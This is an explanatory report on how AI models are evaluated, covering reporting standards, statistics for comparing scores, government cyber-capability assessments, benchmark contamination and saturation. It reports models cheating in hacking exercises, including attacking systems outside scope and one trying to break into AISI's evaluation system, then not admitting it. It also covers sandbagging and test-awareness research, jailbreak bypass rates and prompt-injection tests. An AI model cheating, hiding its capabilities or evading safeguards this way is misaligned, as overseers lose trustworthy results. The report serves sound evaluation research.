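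Eighteen civil rights and civil society groups want NIST's draft guidance to require tests for discrimination in fields such as housing, lending and employment, along with monitoring after release. In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance describes trying out the draft on language models that recommended houses to buyers, to see whether they steered people by race. It concluded that the most important decisions came at the start, in choosing what to measure. An evaluator could follow every later step correctly and never look for discrimination.

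They also asked for advice on what to do when a test finds harm. NIST could suggest options, but guidance that tells a company to withdraw a product would be close to regulation, which the centre has no power to enforce. The alliance's practical points are easier to adopt. Its staff checked by hand and found invented answers and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. They also warned that an evaluation can stop working if the company that provides the grading model retires it.

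NIST does not seem to have published a final version. The Network was still citing the draft in July 2026, and the centre's news list on NIST's website had no mention of one in early December.

### What the Network left out

The Network excluded red-team tests of safeguards, evaluations of agents, assessments of expert-level skill, tests of a model's tendencies, and human uplift studies. It also left out how to build a new test and how to interpret the results.

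The paint company can mostly ignore the exclusions, but they matter a great deal to anyone worried about the most capable models. If a ministry wanted to know whether the same model could help a novice make a nerve agent, a score of 80% on graduate chemistry would be a reason to look further. The guide gives no procedure for the next steps, which would be to test the safeguards, run the model as an agent, and compare novices using the model with novices using only a search engine. AISI has called question sets a broad but shallow first look, and they are the part of its work that the Network has standardised.

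Other documents cover some of the rest. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a draft about human uplift ("SI" stands for superintelligence). The Network plans to cover agents next, and for now refers evaluators to NIST's draft and METR's example protocol, among other sources.

OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 is also mainly about agents. It asks evaluators to state whether they are measuring a model's best performance, comparing models or testing safeguards, because each needs a different set-up. If a model's best score is still rising when the budget runs out, they should report it as a lower bound. To test safeguards, they should mount the strongest credible attack within a stated budget, since a weak attack makes the safeguards look better than they are and an unlimited one may make them look worse. AISI's experts, for instance, used OpenAI's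 Codex to build a scaffold that applied, throughout long exchanges, the same trick for bypassing GPT-5.5's safeguards.

The playbook also recommends reporting the expected cost of a success along with the success rate. Suppose an agent plans a workable chemical synthesis in 5% of attempts, and each attempt costs $15. The expected cost of a workable plan is $15 / 0.05, or $300, which a determined user could easily afford even though the success rate looks poor. This assumes that the user can tell which plan works, which is often easy in hacking but may be the hard part in chemistry.

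Evaluators should also look for anything that distorts a score, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5, in effect, that high scores might lead its developer to remove abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control samples. The correct answers are therefore weaker evidence against sandbagging than they first appear. Readers know this only because Apollo could examine the reasoning and reported what it found.

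OpenAI is advising outsiders on how to test its own products, which is a reason for some caution. Its advice on elicitation is not obviously self-serving, because a strong set-up makes a model look more dangerous as well as more capable. Its list of what evaluators should report omits statistical error and the evaluator's ties to the developer.

### Reporting the result

Canada's AI Safety Institute includes both in its proposed minimum for an evaluation report. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which the institute wrote for the Network's series of companion posts, also lists the test's purpose and method, the model's version and settings, and the limits on what readers can conclude.

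The Canadian institute favours openness by default, but advises evaluators to hold back dangerous content, methods of breaking safeguards, and some of the test items. It suggests giving different readers different levels of detail. For a test on chemical weapons, the public might get a general description, trusted government bodies could see more, and the developer would be told the specific weaknesses it needs to fix.

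A template would make such reports easier to compare, and the Network's members have endorsed the idea. But UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that participants in their discussions could not agree on how flexible a template should be. A rigid template fits neither chemistry questions nor human uplift studies well, while a loose one lets evaluators leave out inconvenient information.

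Evaluation Cards, a project by Reuel and colleagues, automatically collects published results and combines them with descriptions of the benchmarks and models, so evaluators don't have to fill in another form. The team based its framework on 52 papers about evaluation practice and refined it in interviews with 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. The framework covers a test's design, preparation, execution, and later maintenance and publication. The website turns part of the framework into a record with 28 fields and derives four signals for readers.

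| Signal | What it tells readers | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether basic settings for a rerun are public | Temperature and maximum answer length; for agents, also the scaffold, plan and limits |
| Completeness | How much of the 28-field record exists | Goals, definitions, scoring, intended uses, known limitations and so on |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and the benchmark's known risks | The evaluator's declared relationship to the developer; risk labels |
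| Comparability | Whether scores for the same measure differ by more than 5% | At least two reports, with their settings |

Each score also has a path showing where it came from. For example, the path for a claimed GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH" leads to the advanced section of MATH-500, a version of that benchmark. A reader who saw "80% in chemistry" could likewise find out which questions the firm used and how it scored them.

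The signals are only a first check. The reproducibility signal doesn't account for hardware, although memory limits alone can change an agent's score by several points. Because the comparability signal doesn't account for chance, it would flag a six-point difference between two honestly obtained results on a 50-question test. Evaluation Cards gives no grades and has no pass mark.

STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, is much narrower. It specifies what developers should include in the reports they publish with their models, whereas Evaluation Cards gathers whatever anyone has published. Reuel and colleagues classify STREAM as a partial reporting framework, with no format for data from individual runs and no separate record of the benchmarks. But a standard for one field can require more specific information. For example, a check for missing temperature settings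 would not have caught Google DeepMind's failure to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with human experts. For the ministry's question about nerve agents, a STREAM report would probably be more useful than a general card, but the card would be better for finding every published chemistry score for the model.

### Shared software

An evaluator who has only a report, even a good one, must rebuild the test from its description. Software such as Inspect removes much of that work. It already has routines for sending questions to a model, handling errors and recording results, so the testing firm only has to write the parts specific to its chemistry test. The firm can then share the code and its version number. Another laboratory can run the same test on a different model by changing one component, and can check the logs if a result is surprising.

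This makes a protocol repeatable for people who use the same version of the same software, but it does not make scores comparable between programs, as the TruthfulQA results showed. Common software can also spread a mistake to everyone who uses it, but a mistake in shared code is easier to find and correct than one in a private script because more people are looking at it.

### Who follows the standards

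No one is required to follow any of these documents. NIST's practices are voluntary, the Network's guide is advice, and Evaluation Cards only makes omissions visible. OpenAI has slightly more influence over the evaluators of its own models, and it asks them to include at least a baseline run through Codex. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the closest thing to an obligation that the Network mentions. Companies that sign its safety chapter must show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible.

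The Network's guide is less than five months old, and there seems to be no study of its uptake. The best evidence on current practice comes from Evaluation Cards, in which Reuel and colleagues surveyed 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. They grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, and found that 96.5% of these lacked at least one of the basic settings needed for a rerun. Temperature was missing from 93.9% and the maximum answer length from 95.6%. For agents, the plan and the limits of the test were always missing.

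For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both developers and outside evaluators had reported results. Developers' entries included none of the basic settings, while outside evaluators' entries included 16.6% of them on average. Because the comparison covers the same models and benchmarks, differences in what the two groups chose to run cannot explain the gap.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The project collects much of its data automatically from leaderboards and public repositories, so a setting that a developer reported deep in a technical report may count as missing. The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the 28-field record, or about three fields. But the team had matched only 211 of the 635 benchmarks to descriptions, and many fields were bound to be empty for the rest. The survey is better evidence that the information is hard to find than that evaluators never published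 it.

When different organisations did report the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases (51.9%). Some of these differences are due to chance, and the sample is small because few results have a second source.

The survey's data predate the Network's guide, so they serve as a baseline for it. They may also indicate which advice will be hardest to spread. In preregistration, evaluators write down and review their plans before testing. The guide's glossary describes this as best practice, but the guide doesn't include it among its steps. In the survey, the field for a link to such a plan was empty for every benchmark.

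Shared software has had more visible success. According to OpenAI, METR replaced its own testing program, Vivaria, with Inspect. The repository that supplies Evaluation Cards with its run data can convert results from Inspect, HELM and the Evaluation Harness into one format. Evaluators have a reason to use such tools because they save work, whereas a carefully completed report mostly benefits other people.

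## Comparing two systems under one standard

Suppose the paint company is choosing between two models and wants to know which answers chemistry questions better. Under the Network's guide, evaluators should score every model's answers with the same criteria, marking scheme and grader. They may vary the prompts and settings from model to model if they want to find the best each can do.

### What has to stay the same

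Two scores on the same benchmark can break the rule on scoring, which has no exceptions. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known weaknesses in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model tries to build an attack for each weakness and can earn up to 16 flags, for steps ranging from crashing the program to running code of its own choosing. The Chinese company Z.ai states in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that it pools the flags from three rounds of each task. CAISI reports the percentage of flags captured and does not mention pooling. Pooling raises the score in the same way as counting a question as solved if any of several tries succeeds, so readers should not compare the two figures.

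The right choice of prompts depends on the question. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used a prompt from the developer for its mathematics tests. The prompt asked the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. It contained no mathematical advice, yet scores were 5–10% lower without it. With it, GLM-5.2 scored about the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model. Requiring the same plain prompt for every model would have made GLM-5.2 look clearly worse at mathematics than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

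Using separate prompts for two models makes the comparison misleading when the evaluator works harder on one model's prompts than on the other's. An engineer who has used one company's models for years will probably write better prompts for them without meaning to favour them. A full record of the tuning would reveal the imbalance, but giving each model the same number of tuning attempts would be better.

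Tests with tailored prompts also don't show some buyers how well a model will work for them. If the paint company's chemists will type whatever comes to mind, the firm should test both models with the same ordinary wording. A model that needs a special format to do well is a worse product for this buyer, even if it can answer chemistry questions just as well in that format.

### Whether a three-point lead is real

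The firm asks both models the same 200 questions, once each. The first model gets 160 right (80%) and the second gets 166 (83%).

The usual formula for the standard error of a gap between two scores p₁ and p₂ on n questions each is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

The standard error of the 3-point gap is √(0.80 × 0.20/200 + 0.83 × 0.17/200), or about 3.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −4.6 to 10.6 points, so the second model could be much better or somewhat worse.

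This formula assumes that the models answered separate sets of questions. But they answered the same ones, and most of those questions say nothing about which model is better. Suppose both models were right on 152 questions and both were wrong on 26. Only the second model solved 14 questions, and only the first solved 8. The firm can give each question a value of 1 if only the second model solved it, −1 if only the first did, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the three-point gap, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n. With b questions solved only by the second model and c only by the first, that comes to

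SE = √{[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²]/n}

With these numbers, the standard error of the difference is √[(22/200 − 0.03²)/200], or about 2.3 points. Pairing the answers removes much of the uncertainty because the models tend to fail on the same hard questions. If their failures were unrelated, they would disagree on about 60 questions instead of 22.

The new interval runs from about −1.6 to 7.6 points, so it is still unclear whether one model is better. The 22 disagreements alone lead to the same conclusion. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 22 tosses would split 14 to 8 or more unevenly about 29% of the time.

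More questions would help. For a three-point gap to be just significant at the same rate of disagreement, the firm needs

n = (1.96/0.03)² × (0.11 − 0.03²)

or about 470 questions. If each model answered its own set, it would need nearly 1,300 per model. But even 470 is optimistic. If the second model really is three points better, the measured gap will come out below three points about half the time, and the firm will miss the difference. An 80% chance of detecting it requires replacing 1.96 with 2.8, which raises the number to about 950. This kind of calculation is called a power analysis, and the Network advises evaluators to do one, where possible, before they choose the number of questions.

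Outsiders can seldom do the paired calculation, because it requires the result for every question and most reports give only averages. This is a practical reason to publish results for individual questions, as NIST's draft advises.

The paint company may not need 950 questions, though. The paired interval already makes it unlikely that the second model is more than 8 points better. If the second model costs three times as much and the chemists check important answers anyway, the company can reasonably buy the first.

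### These questions, or questions like them

A score of 83% on a 200-question test can mean that a model answers 83% of those questions correctly on average, or that it would answer about 83% of similar questions correctly. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of its AI 800-3 guidance from February 2026, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalised accuracy. The two estimates are often nearly the same, though their margins of error differ noticeably.

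The imaginary chemistry model's results had a variance of 0.11 between questions and 0.05 between tries at the same question. Only the second variance affects the standard error of benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed. With one try at each of 200 questions, that standard error is √(0.05/200), or 1.6 points. Both variances affect the standard error of generalised accuracy, which stays at 2.8 points. Ten tries at each question reduce the standard error to 0.5 points for benchmark accuracy, but only to 2.4 for generalised accuracy.

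An evaluator can therefore be almost certain which of two models is better on a particular benchmark and still not know which is better in general. Dividing the standard deviation by √n gives a margin that is valid for generalised accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. The paint company cares about generalised accuracy because its chemists won't be asking the benchmark's questions.

AI 800-3 also proposes a more elaborate method, the generalised linear mixed model. In a simple version, the chance p that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty δ correctly is given by

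log[p/(1 − p)] = θ − δ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The method treats each AI model's ability as a fixed unknown number and the difficulties of the questions as random draws from a bell-shaped distribution. This mixture of fixed and random quantities gives the method its name. Because it estimates the whole distribution of difficulties, it can predict how a model would do on new questions from the same distribution.

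NIST tried the method on 22 leading models and three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. Its estimates of generalised accuracy were close to those from plain averages but had narrower confidence intervals. The added precision comes from further assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

The method also shows differences that an average hides. The models found GPQA Diamond's chemistry questions particularly hard, and the question writers' difficulty labels poorly predicted which questions the models would find difficult. On another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, they performed more consistently across repeated tries at the same question, but their scores varied more between questions. Evaluators could use these differences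 to separate predictable failures from unpredictable ones, as the Princeton researchers wanted.

However, no statistical model can make a benchmark resemble the buyer's work. "Similar questions" means questions from an imagined larger set, and the benchmark is assumed to be a fair sample of that set. GPQA Diamond contains only questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, and few of the questions at a paint factory fit that description.

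### CAISI's scale for models

CAISI uses a closely related method, item response theory, to combine many benchmarks into one measure of ability. Psychologists developed it to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. CAISI treats the models as students and uses the same formula for the chance of a correct answer. It then scales the ability scores so that a 400-point difference corresponds to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task.

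In April 2026, CAISI used it to compare DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights (the numbers that make it work) and run it. CAISI gave every model acting as an agent the same scaffold and a token budget calculated the same way, and used the settings DeepSeek recommended for its model. Some of the results are below, as percentages except in the last row.

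| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 81 | 79 | 74 | 73 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 60 | 44 | 41 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | 46 | no result |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 90 | 87 |
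| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 | 90 |
| Estimated ability, with 95% interval | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

GPT-5.5 is 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The 51-point gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini is much less certain. Its margin of error is about 54 points if the errors in the two estimates are independent, so the models may be equally able.

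CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results had put the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. Both sets of scores may be accurate, because they come mostly from different benchmarks. CAISI's choice of benchmarks deserves more trust, since it committed to the list before seeing the results. Two of its nine benchmarks, PortBench and a restricted set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, were also unpublished, which reduces the risk of contamination, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did poorly on both.

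But "eight months behind" also depends on how CAISI weights the results. It gives equal weight to hacking, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. A tutoring company that needs only mathematics would find DeepSeek V4 Pro ahead of Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, though by only 1 to 5 points. The formula can't reflect such an exception because it gives the more capable model a better chance on every task, so it summarizes many tests reasonably well but is a poor guide to any particular one.

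The evaluation also compared what DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini cost on tasks that both solved. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. This comparison is fair to a model whose failures cost little, but it leaves out what a buyer pays for failed attempts. A buyer with varied software work could conclude that the two models offer similar ability for the money and that GPT-5.5 is clearly more capable than either.

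CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 placed the model level with GPT-5.2 overall, about six months behind, and level with Opus 4.6 in hacking, about four months behind. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 fell between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in programming ability. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% with a standard error of 4.5 points, and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% with a standard error of 4.0. The 19-point gap is more than three times its standard error of 6.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But PortBench measures one kind of programming, and GLM-5.2 could still match Opus 4.8 on others.

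The same report shows why it matters which accuracy a margin refers to. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 1.1 points. With 41 tasks, a margin that small could account for the choice of tasks only if task scores had a standard deviation of about 7 points (1.1 × √41). They probably varied far more, because the strongest models ran code of their own choosing on about half the tasks and failed to on the rest. The margin therefore probably describes benchmark accuracy. It suggests that the result is reliable for these 41 weaknesses in V8, but a government that wanted to know about attacks on other software should be much less sure.

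CAISI's recent series covers only Chinese models, and NIST says the centre's work includes assessing the state of international competition. Critics therefore have a reason to suspect its choice of questions, if not its calculations. CAISI did take some care to be fair. It downloaded GLM-5.2's weights, ran them on its own servers, and reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check that its copy worked properly.

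### How AISI measured the gap in months

AISI reached a similar conclusion with different tests. Its finding that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking rests on two kinds of evidence, which it describes in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

The first is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones for specialists with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2's average success rate matched those of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. CAISI, using different tests, had also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, and the agreement between the two institutes is better evidence than either result alone. The pattern held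 at every level of difficulty, but the evidence at the highest level is limited because it had only eight tasks.

The second is The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A model starts with a foothold inside and must complete 32 steps to take over the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading models at hacking even when it was new. "Four to seven months" is therefore a fair description of GLM-5.2's lag but understates DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

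AISI considers the simulated network weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has few such simulations and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to elicit their best performance, and correcting for that would shorten the lag. It had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag seems to have shortened, though again only in hacking.

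The lag gives governments a rough estimate of how long defenders have before anyone can download abilities that companies now offer only under supervision. But it is based on older models that have already been matched, and AISI warns that it doesn't predict when open-weight models will match the large advances of April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was four months behind in hacking, yet it captured 21.4% of the flags on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

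Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, provided a partial test of the estimated lag. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview could. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had restricted access to its own model on the grounds that others would soon catch up. But CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once. This was the firm's best recorded result for an open-weight model, but still behind the leading models.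 A lag of several months still looks about right, though these results don't establish it precisely.

### One model, two institutes

In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They had also jointly evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, while the weights were still private.

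They used ExploitBench and The Last Ones, with these results:

| Model | ExploitBench score | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 17 |
| Strongest US models | well above Kimi K3 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one of its ten runs, while the two most successful closed models had done so in six and seven. Ten runs give only a rough success rate, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. But a single success shows that the model can do it, and a government worried about misuse may care more about that than about the rate. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation had no defenders, and setting off alarms had no consequences, so the result is weak evidence of how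 the model would perform against well-protected networks.

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 did not run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 weaknesses. The strongest models did so on an average of 20. This count is more useful to a defender than the overall score, because a model can collect many flags for crashing programs without taking control of one.

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's separate report only days earlier, against 24% here. The difference is small, but comparing Kimi K3's score here with GLM-5.2's earlier score would widen Kimi K3's lead from 8 points to nearly 11. It is safer to compare models only within one report, even when the tester and the benchmark are the same.

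UK AISI and CAISI call their assessment preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model, and Kimi K3's place on CAISI's ability scale is based on ExploitBench alone. They also do not give each institute's separate scores for the same test, which would have shown how closely two government laboratories agree when they follow the same protocol. They did, however, work quickly and produce a single set of results for both governments.

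### Why the most capable model is not the least safe

These rankings of hacking ability don't show how dangerous the models are, and a leading model isn't necessarily better in every way, including safety. This is partly because the institutes tested ability and safety on different versions of the models.

For its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI measured the American models' abilities with their system-level safeguards switched off, to find the most that they could do. These safeguards are protections outside the model, such as programs that detect and block dangerous requests. CAISI ran the safety tests on the public versions, with the safeguards on. Ordinary users of the American models therefore can't get the full hacking ability that CAISI measured. GLM-5.2 has no such safeguards when people run it on their own computers, so anyone who does this gets the hacking ability shown in its scores.

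The safety tests did not produce a single ranking either. In one test, the models worked as office assistants while attackers hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI chose the most effective of 31 public attacks separately for each model but scored the results the same way, following the Network's rule. None of the 31 succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI had a program search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American ones.

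GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to build working attacks in ten ExploitBench tasks without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models did. The paint company might let an assistant read its email, so it would care most about the results on hidden instructions, while a government would care more about the results on working attacks and biology.

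Lack of ability can also look like safety. A model that can't write a working attack is harmless in that respect whether or not it refuses, and it may become dangerous after an upgrade if its safeguards stay the same. Tests can overstate danger too. CAISI's biology test checked whether models answered and how much detail they gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so a model that gave detailed but useless instructions would look as unsafe as one that gave good ones.

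Any safety score for an open-weight model is provisional at best, because users can remove the model's tendency to refuse. Even without removing it, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. An independent tester should repeat this comparison, since Anthropic was testing a rival's product against its own, but GLM-5.3's weakness is consistent with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 never refused to build an attack.

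Price also affects the risk. AISI estimates that a full run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro could be good value for a company testing its own defences, even though it doesn't get as far. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one Opus 4.6 run, on private computers where no developer could detect the attempts or cut off access.

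## What happens to a test once it is published

Suppose the testing firm puts its 200 chemistry questions online, with the answers, so others can check its work. AI companies gather training text from much of the public web, so the next models may learn the answers. A developer who filters out the file can still train its model on similar questions and find out what the grader rewards. After a year or two, every leading model scores about 97%, and the test no longer helps the paint company choose between them.

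### How a public benchmark wears out

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems, in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination and faulty tests as the reasons.

The problems came from public software projects, where anyone can also read the original fixes that serve as reference answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some problems.

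Engineers also reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one case the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark (0.594 × 138 / 500), so a model that had never seen the fixes would be unlikely to score much above 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%. A model that has memorized a fix can pass even an unfair test, so a higher score near the top of the scale may only reflect more memorization. CAISI was still using the benchmark two months later, when it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models.

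OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. After another audit, the company estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some of these had tests that accepted incomplete fixes, which may partly explain the high scores.

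### How much of a score is memory

In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reported a direct measurement of contamination in four base models. A base model has learned to continue text but has not had the later training that turns it into a chatbot. The researchers gave each one a few solved examples and a question from a benchmark, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions and answers from the same test that were not in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced a spelling mistake ("examble") from HumanEval, a programming benchmark. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question, any options and the reference answer all matched the original.

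| Base model | HumanEval items leaked | GSM8K (school mathematics) items leaked | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Average with no credit for leaked items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last, but this correction is harsh because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. On GSM8K, ERNIE scored 91.2%, or 17.2% with no credit for leaked questions. It must therefore have answered about 92% of the leaked questions correctly and about 86% of the others, which made up 19.9% of the test (17.2 / 19.9). ERNIE may be good at school mathematics whether or not it has seen the questions, or it may have seen many of the others too, in forms that the strict matching rule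 missed. The score is nearly useless as evidence of ability because it fits both explanations.

Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark without training on its items. The same researchers ran two agents on 89 programming tasks and on altered versions of them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks may be harder, so tuning may not explain the whole drop.

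In 9 of 63 Terminal-Bench tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed requirements that appeared only in the hidden grading tests, while its predecessor did so in one. When the researchers asked it to list its instructions for harmonising a tune in the style of Bach, it included the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. A trained musician might guess those ranges, but the pattern across tasks suggests that grading code can leak as well as questions.

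### When the scores reach the ceiling

A benchmark can also become saturated because models have mastered it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, judged 29 of 60 benchmarks to be highly saturated, using the index

S = exp(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the gap between them. The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to SE, and a value of 0.7 or more counts as high.

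The figure of 29 depends on an unusual formula for the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treated a test with n questions as if it had only √n. If the best and fifth-best scores on a 400-question test are 90% and 88%, the index is 0.96, which they class as very high. With all 400 questions in the formula, it would be 0.44, or moderate. Using the full number changed the ranking of the benchmarks only slightly, but it moved more than four-fifths of them to a different category.

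Benchmarks with private test items were no less saturated than public ones. This is weak evidence, since the sample had only four private benchmarks. But the result is to be expected, because secrecy can prevent memorisation but can't stop models from improving until a fixed set of questions is too easy for them.

### Passing without doing the task

An agent with tools can also cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. Evaluators who use the word don't necessarily mean that the model intends to deceive anyone.

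AISI looked for cheating by five leading models in hacking exercises. Each exercise hides a "flag", a string of letters and numbers, in a simulated computer system, and the model has to break in and find it while staying within set limits. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. A language model served as a monitor and reviewed the full record of each run. AISI had refined the monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples of cheating that people had identified.

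*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports how often five models attempted to cheat, over 475 runs each: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. If the runs are independent, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is about three standard errors, but the differences among OpenAI's models could be chance. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter more. The rates are lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

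Some models searched the internet for solutions, and some attacked computers that were not part of the exercise. In one evaluation, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system, which set off a security alert but did no damage.

The models did not reliably admit to cheating when AISI asked about their behaviour, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some described the action accurately but said it was allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In a few cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Evaluators therefore have to check what a model did, which takes time. AISI's staff read transcripts before publishing a score. They believe they have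 caught all successful cheating, but they can't rule out having missed some.

CAISI found fewer cases, but it counted only runs that a model had passed by cheating, while AISI counted every attempt, successful or not. The two sets of figures therefore don't show that models cheated less in American tests. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's old transcripts and found that models had passed by cheating in at least 4.8% of runs on an internal version of CVE-Bench, a set of hacking tasks, and in about 0.3% on both SWE-bench Verified and another hacking benchmark.

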